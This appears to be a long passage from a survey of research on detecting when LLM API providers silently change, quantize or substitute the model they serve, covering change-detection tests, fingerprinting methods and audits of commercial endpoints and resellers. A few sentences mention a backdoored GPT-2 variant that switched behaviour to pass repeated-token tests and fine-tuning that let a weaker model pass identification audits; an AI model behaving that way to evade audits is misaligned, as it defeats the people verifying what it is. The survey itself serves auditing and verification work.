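LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by training a small add-on to the weights. Each fine-tuning step uses one real conversation between a user and GPT-4. The researchers chose these conversations to make the fine-tuning hard to detect, because they resemble what chat models already produce. The largest changes destroy the model, so any test should detect them.

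The first experiments used 290 variants of five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran 1,000 tests on each original model with nothing changed, and 1,000 tests comparing each variant with its original. They calculated the ROC AUC for each variant and averaged the results.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

The method that Chauvin and colleagues tested on this benchmark, logprob tracking, needs an endpoint that returns logprobs. It works as follows:

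1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output, with the logprobs of the most probable tokens. Do this ten times for the reference and ten times for the new sample.
2. List every token that appears in any of the 20 replies. If a reply doesn't include one of them, fill in the lowest logprob in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob over the ten replies on each side.
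4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to find out whether the result is larger than serving noise would explain.

The test needs far fewer replies when logprobs are available, because they give a token's probability directly. If the probability rises from 50% to 55%, the logprob rises by 0.095. If serving noise gives that logprob a standard deviation of 0.05, then with ten replies on each side the rise is more than four times the standard error of the difference, and the test would almost certainly detect it. Detecting the same rise by counting how often the token appears in the text takes about 1,600 replies on each side.

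The researchers created realistic serving noise by processing their prompts in shuffled batches with unrelated requests from real conversations. They tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest did only about one percentage point better than the prompt "x". Fine-tuning a model or adding noise to its weights changes weights throughout the model, which may explain why an arbitrary prompt is enough to detect the change.

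The researchers compared logprob tracking with the Hamming test and with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. In the benchmark test, the tester asks each question repeatedly and checks whether the share of correct answers has changed.

| Test | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
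| Hamming test | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking was clearly more accurate than the Hamming test. Its lead over the algebra questions is less certain, since the intervals overlap, but it costs over 2,000 times less. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt every hour. Each test in the experiment used ten new replies per prompt, so a tester would have to combine ten hours of replies or pay ten times as much to test every hour. For logprob tracking, ten requests an hour would still cost about $1.40 a year.

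Pruning shows the difference in sensitivity best. Logprob tracking kept an AUC of at least 0.9 even with one weight in 1,024 removed, the smallest amount tested. The algebra questions reached 0.9 only with one weight in 16 removed, and the Hamming test only with half of them removed.

### Why LoRA updates are hardest to detect

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three tests to detect. Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently, whereas LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to some of the model's matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. In TinyChange, the corrections have rank 8, meaning that each is a sum of only eight rank-one matrices, and they apply only to the attention layers.

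Chauvin and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B before and after each kind of training.

| Training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 steps | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 steps | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA change the model about as much as one step of full fine-tuning. The researchers explain this by treating the LoRA update as an approximation of the full one. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the best approximation of rank $k$ keeps the $k$ strongest. Its size is

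$$\|A_k\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}$$

This is smaller than the full update, which includes all the patterns.

The argument explains why a LoRA update should be smaller, but not why it should be 3,000 times smaller after one step. The training settings probably matter too. TinyChange trains LoRA at a learning rate of one millionth, the same very low rate it uses for full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher and a LoRA rank of 64, and their rank test detected training on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. The TinyChange result therefore applies to very light LoRA training. If a provider used LoRA to change a model's behaviour noticeably, the change would probably be easier to detect.

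### Detecting the same changes from text alone

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT, which monitors the first token of replies to border inputs. They tested it on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using an extended version of TinyChange. This version extended full and LoRA fine-tuning to as many as 4,096 steps. Its smallest pruned variants lost about one weight in a million, and its weakest noise was about 30,000 times weaker than the weakest in the original version.

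The researchers first tested 20,000 very short prompts on each model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. They then compared ways of dividing a fixed number of requests among border inputs. Ten requests for each of five border inputs worked better than 50 requests for one, probably because a small change may not break a given tie. They settled on five border inputs with three new replies each.

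With these 15 one-token replies, B3IT reached a ROC AUC of about 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly tests. At that price, the next-best text-only method, the Hamming test at temperature zero, reached 0.61. The Hamming test reached 0.88 at $67 a year, and no other text-only method reached 0.9 at any price the researchers tried. Logprob tracking was only somewhat better than B3IT.

B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. That is high for such a small change, but a single test result is still weak evidence, so an operator would want to see the difference persist over several tests.

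B3IT costs $2.20 and logprob tracking costs $0.14, but the first figure covers all 15 requests in each test, while the second covers only one request an hour. If logprob tracking also collected a full new sample every hour, it would cost about $1.40. In the laboratory, then, a tester who can't see logprobs loses a little accuracy and pays about 50% more.

### Why the same test scores differently

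All these comparisons include the Hamming test, which looks strong in some and weak in others. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% for it. In the logprob paper, its ROC AUC is 0.670, well below that of the algebra questions, but in the B3IT paper it does better than they do.

Part of the discrepancy arises because power and ROC AUC are on different scales. Averaging over a graded benchmark also complicates the comparison. A test that always detects a third of the variants and does no better than chance on the rest would score 0.67, almost exactly the Hamming test's result. Adding more tiny changes to the benchmark would lower that score even if the test stayed the same.

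The logprob paper used the Hamming test's original settings of 25 prompts, 50-token replies and ten replies per prompt, so a smaller budget can't explain the low score. But the changes tested also differ. Gao and colleagues mostly tested quantization and watermarking, and their lightest fine-tuning took 42 steps. TinyChange includes much lighter training and has no quantized or watermarked variants.

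Logprob tracking and B3IT may well detect the rounding of weights to 8 bits, since it resembles adding a little noise to each weight, but neither paper's benchmark tests this. Their high scores on TinyChange are therefore not evidence that they detect the 8-bit copies that the other two tests missed.

Results also depend on which models are tested. Gao and colleagues found that the Hamming test had only 12% power against the 4-bit Gemma-2 9B, and Zhu and colleagues also found it harder to detect than the 4-bit Llama or Mistral. An average over several Llama models will therefore look better than an average that includes Gemma.

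Other papers also changed how they ran the Hamming test:

| Source | Prompts | New replies per prompt | Tokens per reply | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 25 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, logprob paper | 25 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, B3IT paper | 25 | 10 | 5 | Several, including 0 |
| *AgentProv* | 25 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

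*AgentProv* ran the test on 1,250 new replies, while Zhu and colleagues ran it on 100. *API-TAIL* (2026) used only two replies per prompt in one comparison. Differences of this size can change the result completely. For example, using five times as many replies raised the power to detect an 8-bit Llama from 30% to 96%.

Temperature probably helps to explain why the Hamming test and the algebra questions swapped ranks. The logprob paper ran the algebra questions at a temperature of 0.1, where near-ties magnify small changes, and the Hamming test at 1. The B3IT paper also ran both tests at zero, where the Hamming test did best. But it also changed the models, the reply length and the number of reference replies, so the results don't isolate the effect of temperature.

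*API-TAIL* also changed the formula of the rank test. The number of local replies that an endpoint's reply outscores can be anything from 0 to 100. That makes 101 possible outcomes, so dividing by 100 doesn't give a perfectly uniform share. *API-TAIL* corrects this by counting the endpoint's reply as one of 101. The effect is small, but results that two papers report for "the rank test" may come from slightly different tests.

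### From the laboratory to a commercial endpoint

The largest model in the TinyChange experiments has 9 billion parameters. Many commercial models are far larger, and changes to them may be easier or harder to detect than these results suggest. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the Hamming test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3.1 8% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter version and every time for the 70-billion-parameter version.

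The simulated traffic reproduces only part of the noise on a real endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues varied the other requests in each batch but kept the hardware and software the same, and they drew both samples for their false alarm tests from a single collection of replies. On a commercial endpoint, the reference may come from a different week, with a different load and different machines. The laboratory AUCs measure how well a test separates a changed model from batch noise, so a threshold that works in the laboratory could raise many false alarms in practice. Zhu and colleagues made a limited check by running the same models on two kinds of GPU. The rank test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the Hamming test in 8% to 14%, compared with the intended 5%.

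None of the experiments includes a provider who knows the test and tries to defeat it. A request for one token in reply to "x" is easy to recognise, and a provider could answer such requests with the old model or its stored logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because the inconsistency could be discovered and damage the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would. The rank test's ordinary prompts offer better protection, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it against a provider who diverts only the prompts least likely to reveal the substitution.

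A provider can also make a test more expensive without intending to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the logprob paper, this raises the yearly cost of sending one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70.

Finally, logprob tracking and B3IT examine only the first token. This caused a problem even in the laboratory, where OLMo-2 7B began every reply with the same token, so the researchers had to use the second one for B3IT. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might leave the first token unchanged. The Hamming and rank tests cover more of the reply, but in the main experiments they used only the first 50 and 30 tokens, respectively, so they could miss a change that affects only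 the end of a long answer.

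## Experiments on whether one method can answer both questions

In their logprob paper, Chauvin and colleagues claim that a change detector can often be converted into an identifier, and vice versa, but they do not test this. Several other experiments do use one set of prompts for both tasks.

To turn a change detector into an identifier, the tester stores a sample of replies from every candidate, compares the endpoint's replies with each sample, and names the closest candidate. The tester looks for the closest candidate rather than an exact match because an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, for example, could fail an equality test against every stored model, including the original. This method always names a candidate, even when the endpoint serves none of them, so the tester also needs a rejection threshold. If the prompts are the same for all candidates, one round of queries to the endpoint is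 enough, but prompts tailored to each candidate require a separate round for each.

An identifier can also be used to detect changes. The tester runs it on an endpoint while the endpoint is known to be good, and records the name it returns and the strength of the match. The tester then repeats the run later and raises an alarm if the name changes or the match weakens. This works only if the change affects the score, but LLMmap is trained to give similar scores to one model in different configurations.

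### Border inputs on other endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues collected data that show how well B3IT, their text-only change detector, would identify models. They searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and checked whether one endpoint's border inputs were also border inputs on another. They report the result as an odds ratio, where the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. A ratio of 1 would mean that a border input from the first endpoint is no more likely than any other prompt to be a border input on the second.

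For endpoints that served the same model from different providers, the odds ratio was 2.40 (95% interval 2.12 to 2.72), based on 28 models on 86 endpoints. For endpoints with different models, it was 1.07 (interval 1.04 to 1.11). Chauvin and colleagues call the first a strong correlation and the second essentially none, which is what they expected from prompts that react to tiny changes.

Even 2.40 is low for identification, though. If 1% of other prompts are border inputs on the second endpoint, only about 2.4% of the first endpoint's border inputs are too. Repeating the search on an unchanged endpoint should find a much larger share of the same border inputs, since sending a prompt three times reveals an even two-way tie 75% of the time. Providers of the same model therefore seem to have mostly different border inputs, probably because ties depend on numerical precision and inference software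 as well as on the weights. The number of border inputs also varies between providers. The search found 157 in 999 requests to DeepInfra's 4-bit endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2, and none in 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's own endpoint for that model.

A tester could still try to identify a model by counting how many of its known border inputs also work on the unknown endpoint. At a base rate of 1%, the tester would have to distinguish a rate of 2.4% from one of 1.1%. By the usual formula, this takes roughly 500 border inputs for 80% power with a 5% error rate. Finding that many on the reference endpoint would take about 200,000 requests. At a base rate of 10%, about 70 border inputs would be enough.

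Border inputs are better suited to recognising one deployment, meaning a model together with the hardware and software that run it. If an endpoint still gives varied answers to five stored border inputs, it is probably the same deployment as before. If it doesn't, the tester learns almost nothing about which model is answering, because the same model at another provider usually wouldn't give varied answers either.

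### The same prompts for every endpoint

The Stability Monitor, the system that Leshin and colleagues built, avoids the search by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. It asks each prompt many times, for a total of 800 requests with replies of a few tokens each. An embedding model converts every reply into a list of numbers, and the whole collection is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

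$$E(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two replies from the first fingerprint, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the second. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with the first fingerprint's replies at 0 and 1 and the second's at 3 and 4. The average distance between replies from different fingerprints is 3, and the distance between the two replies in each fingerprint is 1, so the energy distance is 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. If the two distributions are the same, the energy distance is zero on average.

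For monitoring, the system compares each new fingerprint with a baseline and calculates a p-value with a permutation test. It then combines the successive p-values using e-values, which measure evidence much as the growing stake does in Li's anytime-valid test. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

Leshin and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-14B to 8 bits and made four other changes on their own server, while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour.

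| Change | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| vLLM to Transformers (inference software) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The smallest change, in temperature, took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect. In each test the monitor reported one change, with no alarms before it or after the new baseline. Leshin and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate or statistical power, and the monitor took only a few fingerprints before each change. Even 50 fingerprints in a row without an alarm would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 6% per fingerprint. One success for each type of change is also too little evidence to estimate reliably how often the monitor would miss a similar one.

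They used the same fingerprints to compare providers of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, over two days in November 2025. Fingerprints from the same provider were closer to each other than to those from any other provider. A tester who knew that one of these providers ran an endpoint could therefore have identified which one by choosing the closest match. The first conversion, from change detector to identifier, thus worked, although on a small closed set and without a measured error rate. It also identified the provider, a finer distinction than identifying the model.

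The system also measures the distance between each provider's replies and the pooled replies of all the others, then divides it by the median distance. A provider with a score of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the median provider. This can reveal an outlier when the tester has no trusted copy of the model, but the scores might barely change if every provider made the same change at once.

In field monitoring in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's Kimi-K2 endpoint triggered a change event, while Moonshot's own Kimi-K2 endpoint triggered none. A stored fingerprint of such an unstable endpoint would soon be a poor reference for identification. In December, the monitor reported a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct for change detection, but a tool that identifies models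 should give the same name before and after the switch.

### Telling apart versions of one model

FLIPS, the method from Richardeau and colleagues, identifies individual instances of a model. It prompts the model to write a random sequence of two tokens, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply into zeros and ones. It then calculates 57 statistics, including 31 from a standard set of tests for random number generators. A classifier built from decision trees learns which statistics are typical of each instance. It chooses the base model, and a second classifier then chooses among that model's instances.

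FLIPS works because language models are bad at producing random sequences. Richardeau and colleagues found that, in most cases, the two tokens had probabilities within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of positions. At the rest, one token was clearly more likely, in a pattern that depends on the model's weights, its instructions and what it has already written. FLIPS collects many small biases over a sequence of at least 100 tokens, whereas B3IT looks for a single position where two tokens are tied.

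The benchmark has 237 instances of 25 open models. Each model runs at four temperatures and with four system prompts, and some also have quantized or abliterated versions. FLIPS named the exact instance 60.1% of the time with eight replies from the endpoint, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. Guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. A version of LLMmap trained on the same instances reached at most 33.4%, and its accuracy stopped improving after about four queries. LLMmap's questions and training were meant to hide differences between instances of the same model, and more replies don't make up for that.

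FLIPS mostly erred by confusing instances of the same model. Its error rate was 1% of that of random guessing for the base model, 5% for the temperature, 19% for the quantization and 25% for the system prompt. Among models at a temperature of 1 with no system prompt, it correctly identified 86.6% of the 4-bit copies but only 60.7% of the 8-bit ones. Accuracy was also low for system prompts that gave the model a conservative persona (57.3%) or a liberal one (55.0%), but it was 86.2% for a prompt known to make models more harmful.

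Averaged over all instances, FLIPS named the right one 76.2% of the time with 32 replies. If a tester used it to detect changes and raised an alarm whenever it named an instance other than the enrolled one, about 24% of checks on an unchanged endpoint would therefore raise a false alarm. The tester could require the new name to appear several times in a row, but this would delay detection and would not help with an instance that FLIPS regularly mistakes for a neighbour.

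After a real change, the new version will often be missing from the database. To test this case, Richardeau and colleagues left out 10% of the instances and trained a detector to answer "Unseen". They set its threshold without using the left-out instances, as a real tester would have to. The detector flagged 41.1% of the unseen samples, and 22.9% of its flags were correct. Since 9.6% of all samples were unseen, these figures imply that it also flagged about 15% of the known ones. Its ROC AUC was 0.684.

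Instances missing from the database were hard to reject because they closely resembled instances in it. In 90.9% of cases, the closest match differed from the unseen instance in one attribute, such as the temperature or the system prompt. When every unseen instance differed from every known one in at least two attributes, the ROC AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The harder case is more realistic because a typical silent update changes one attribute.

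### Recognising a model's descendants

Another approach allows for changes to a model and tests only whether it descends from a known one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the suspected descendant with the possible parent and with a set of unrelated control models. The test finds descent only if the suspected descendant is significantly more similar to the parent than to every control, after correction for multiple comparisons. An extended version searches a list of possible parents. If the test finds no descent, the models may be unrelated, or the tester may have used too few prompts.

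In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML workshop, 2026), Kim and Lee studied an auditor who can't choose the prompts and sees only ordinary traffic with logprobs. They evaluated 182 model variants in six families, using a score based on differences in the likelihood of whole token sequences. The score needs no training and only one logprob per token. It separated descendants of a known model from other members of the same family with a ROC AUC between 0.85 and 1.00.

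An auditor could not use the score to tell which descendant an API was serving or how the variants were related. A provider could therefore replace one fine-tuned version with another without changing the auditor's answer. The method also failed when the system prompt was designed to defeat it. It did not work without logprobs, although methods that compare text still worked if the auditor knew the prompts. Kim and Lee recommend using the score to decide which endpoints need a closer look, and say it is too weak to prove a violation.

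Logprob tracking and Kim and Lee's score both use logprobs, but logprob tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning by comparing an endpoint with its own past, while Kim and Lee's score recognises a model after substantial changes. The information that an endpoint returns therefore does not by itself determine which question a method can answer. The choice of prompts also matters. In tests on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, *Trust from afar* found that whether a test detected an altered model depended more on the prompts than on the kind of alteration. One altered model contained a backdoor that no ordinary set of prompts revealed, but a single query of the right kind exposed it.

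### Flagging a deviation and naming the substitute

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, the closest thing to a combined method. IRIS audits gateways that resell access to models, using only the text of their replies. Like FLIPS, it asks for random output, such as a coin toss, a digit or a short string. It computes 179 statistics from each reply, and a classifier uses them to estimate the probability that each model on a list produced it.

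IRIS uses these probabilities for both detection and identification. For detection, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model wrote each reply, averages the results, and flags the endpoint if the average exceeds a threshold set on genuine replies. For identification, it adds up the log-probabilities separately for each listed model and picks the model with the highest total. If it has flagged the endpoint but the advertised model has the highest total, it names no substitute. In that case, the replies are unusual for the advertised model but resemble those of the other listed models even less.

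Before querying the suspect endpoint, the method also estimates how many replies it will need. Zhang and colleagues expect the error, measured as 1 minus the ROC AUC, to shrink by a constant factor with each extra reply. If a trial on known models gives an error of 0.20 with one reply and 0.10 with two, the error should fall below 0.01 with six. The actual calculation uses trials with up to four replies and adds a safety margin because such extrapolations tend to be slightly optimistic.

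If a gateway sends only some requests to a substitute, IRIS counts "tells", which are replies that would be rare from the advertised model. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of tells from the advertised model, $q$ the share from the substitute and $f$ the share from the endpoint. The estimated fraction of diverted requests is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{f-\alpha_1}{q-\alpha_1}$$

With shares of 5%, 65% and 23%, the estimate is 0.18/0.60, or 30%. If the substitute isn't on the list, $q$ is unknown but can't exceed 100%, so the diverted fraction is at least 0.18/0.95, or about 19%. IRIS doesn't name the substitute if the match would rank among the weakest 5% of matches in trials with listed models.

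On a set of six Qwen3 models, IRIS distinguished the advertised model from the others with a ROC AUC of 0.99. In tests with 17 commercial APIs, when 30% of requests were diverted to a substitute model, it detected the diversion 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. It estimated the diverted fraction to within 0.04 when the substitute was on the list. These results exclude pairs of models whose replies were too similar for the method to work.

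IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these flags to real differences in quantization and low-level software. A buyer who takes every flag as proof of a cheaper model would wrongly accuse many providers. Zhang and colleagues do not aim to detect changes in temperature or other settings, because these bring no extra profit to a gateway that charges by the token. Such changes could still cause a flag, since FLIPS can identify a model's temperature from the same kind of output.

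The relay audit from Miao and colleagues also tests for a difference first and then uses the same replies to identify a substitute. They tested detection on all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, using 250 requests per audit. For four of the models, they estimated that an audit would cost between $0.003 and $0.048. They tested the identification step only in simulations that drew replies from stored data. That step also assumes that the model has been substituted. If the first test detected a difference caused by a hidden system prompt, the identification step could pick a model that the reseller isn't serving, unless the tester keeps the advertised model on the list of candidates.

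*KBF* reduces such false accusations by making the first test less sensitive. It uses prompts about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a model may repeat the same wrong answer, and sets the threshold based on how much the reference model's own answers vary. It detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions among 16 commercial endpoints. This suits a buyer who wants to detect a cheaper substitute, but the result does not show that *KBF* would detect a small update.

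### A cheap alarm followed by identification

IRIS and the relay audit use the same replies for both steps. For logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues instead propose running a small test continuously and investigating more thoroughly after each alarm. Ten one-token requests an hour add up to 87,600 a year. A 250-request identification would take 2.19 million requests a year if run every hour, but only 2,500 if run after each of, say, ten alarms.

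Logprob tracking gives no information about what caused a change. Adding an identifier that ignores small differences would narrow down the explanations.

| Change test | Identification | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Expected model | Same system, or a change too small to detect |
| Change | Expected model | New hardware, quantization, fine-tuning or system prompt |
| Change | Another listed model | Replacement of the model, or an identification error |
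| Change | Unknown | An unlisted model, or an unusual configuration |
| No change | Another listed model | Wrong model from the start, or an identification error |

In the second row, the tester would need a third test, such as repeating the safety evaluation, to tell a harmless move to different hardware from an abliterated copy.

Using different prompts for the two steps could also make the arrangement harder to defeat. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning enabled a weaker model to pass identification audits. In *Trust from afar*, an altered model that switched its behaviour could pass tests made of repeated tokens, but a single test with mixed prompts detected it.

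Chauvin and colleagues did not test their proposal. The experiments with IRIS show that one batch of replies can reveal a swapped model and identify it. Leshin and colleagues show that one set of prompts can detect changes and distinguish providers. Neither study measured how often a separate identifier correctly explains what set off an inexpensive alarm on a live endpoint.

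## Surveys of commercial endpoints

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which model was answering. A survey compares many live endpoints with a reference at about the same time, and the researchers usually can't inspect what is running behind those endpoints.

### Llama endpoints in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues carried out the first large survey in the summer of 2024. They ran their Hamming test, which compares replies position by position, on 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They prompted every endpoint to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets. They also gave the endpoints with 8-billion-parameter models 20 programming problems and 20 everyday instructions, with replies of up to 250 tokens.

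The researchers repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the repetitions rejected equality at the 1% level. Each test cost less than a dollar.

The tests flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Testing with Wikipedia snippets alone would have flagged only eight. The other three failed only on programming problems or instructions.

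A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. The survey compared characters instead of tokens, which makes the test worse at detecting quantization. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI.

Some of the differences were large. The Hamming distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Meta's model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity could still have been serving the right weights at a temperature lower than the requested 1, which would explain why its replies varied less than the reference's. In three sample continuations of a passage about a book, for example, its endpoint gave the same publisher and year every time.

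### A census of one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) surveyed 165 models on OpenRouter using questions with one-word answers. The ten tasks include naming a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour, a random animal and the result of a coin flip. Bruckner asked each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 questions. Most models answered each question 30 times at a temperature of 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. Data collection took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.

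Like FLIPS and IRIS, the method works because language models are bad at giving random answers. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often. On the median question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time.

To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each question and averages it over the questions. This measure uses entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$, which is the unpredictability of an answer in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that never varies has an entropy of 0. The divergence is the entropy of an even mixture of the two distributions minus the average of their own entropies:

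$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Suppose one model answers "heads" to the coin flip 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. Their entropies are 0.47 and 1 bit, which average 0.73. An even mixture of the two says "heads" 70% of the time and has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The divergence is the difference, about 0.15 bits. It would be 0 if the two models had the same distribution, and 1 if they never gave the same answer. If someone picks one of the two models at random and shows you one of its answers, the divergence is how many bits you learn, on average, about which model it was.

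Bruckner then tested how well this distance verifies a claimed model name, with the method engineers use to evaluate fingerprint scanners. A genuine trial splits one model's answers into odd and even repetitions and compares the two halves. An impostor trial compares half of one model's answers with half of another's. There were 165 genuine trials, one per model, and 27,060 impostor trials, one for each ordered pair of different models.

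The verifier accepts the claimed name if the distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects fewer genuine models but accepts more impostors. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where both errors occur at the same rate, was 7.3%. At that threshold, about 12 of the 165 models failed to match themselves, and about 2,000 impostor trials passed. With eight questions instead of 40, the equal error rate was 10.6%, and with one it was 23.3%.

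These figures probably overstate how well the method would catch a dishonest seller. Both halves of a genuine trial come from the same collection run, with about the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared a model with a reference collected from a different provider, the ROC AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Impostor pairs also include many unrelated models, but a seller who wants to save money might substitute a smaller model from the same family, which should be harder to detect.

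The survey also leaves out models whose reasoning the user cannot switch off. An answer given after hidden reasoning comes from a different process than a direct answer, and Bruckner did not want to mix the two.

### The same model at two providers

OpenRouter sometimes sent requests for one model to several providers. This gave Bruckner 34 pairs of providers to compare, covering 31 models.

| Comparison | Median distance |
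|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| Same model, two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The first distance is above zero only because small samples vary. With 15 answers on each side, two samples from the same fair coin differ by about 0.02 on average, and the difference is larger for questions with many possible answers.

Identification and change detection give different answers at intermediate distances. Suppose a buyer measures a distance of 0.227 between an endpoint and a trusted copy of the advertised model. This is about half the usual distance between different models, so the buyer can reasonably accept that the endpoint serves the advertised model. A researcher who wants to know whether last month's results carry over to this endpoint has more reason for doubt, because 0.227 is well above the typical distance between two samples from one deployment.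 The researcher would still need a permutation test to confirm a difference. Some provider pairs have only ten answers per question on each side, which makes their distances noisier.

Ten of the 34 provider pairs were further apart than the 5th percentile of impostor distances, which is the distance that separates the closest 5% of different-model pairs from the rest. These ten pairs therefore differ more than the most similar different models, such as close relatives, but not necessarily more than two typical models. Bruckner overstates the result by saying that they differ more than two distinct models "typically do".

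The distance between Cloudflare's and Parasail's endpoints for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.716, far above the impostor median of 0.463, which is the median distance between different models. The distance between Microsoft Azure's and OpenAI's endpoints for GPT-4 was 0.392, which is large for two endpoints serving the same model but smaller than the distance between most pairs of different models.

Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent causes of such gaps. If a provider stored a reply and sent it again, the answers would vary too little. Bruckner looked for signs of this in the response times and found none.

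### A branded model that matches an open one

By the census's test, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, is indistinguishable from the open model Qwen3-235B. The distance between the two was 0.141, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers.

A company can build a product on open weights, and further training might leave the answers to 40 trivial questions almost unchanged, so the match doesn't show that Writer serves Qwen unmodified or has broken any rule. But a customer paying for an independently developed model has reason to ask how Writer made it.

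Other cases show that a close match is an imperfect guide to ancestry. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base model, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which derives from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training. Across the census, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% expected by chance.

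### Resellers of well-known models

Resellers have more opportunity to substitute a model than a developer serving its own, and several audits in 2026 examined them. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten unnamed commercial gateways. They asked 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography, and required every answer to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. For each model, they trained a classifier on answers from the official API, using features such as whether the answer is correct, how many steps it has and how long those steps are.

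Each gateway answered every question five times, giving 275 answers per model. The table shows the share that the classifier attributed to the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Official API | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 47% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 13% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 58% | 97% |

Some gateways were nearly indistinguishable from the official API by this measure, while others were clearly different. Lin and colleagues say only that the low-scoring gateways may send requests to another model. The percentages don't measure how many requests reached the right model. A gateway that always used GPT-5 but reduced its reasoning or cut off long answers could also score lower, because the classifier relies on the correctness and length of answers.

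Other checks found problems that neither identification nor an equality test would explain. In a 25-turn conversation, the official GPT-4o recalled a user's details at turn 24 in all five runs, but one gateway's version recalled them in only one run. The gateway may have switched models or dropped the start of the conversation. Another gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices and token counts implied.

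*Real Money, Fake Models* examines resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't sell access. The researchers found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers. They audited three of the services between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in total.

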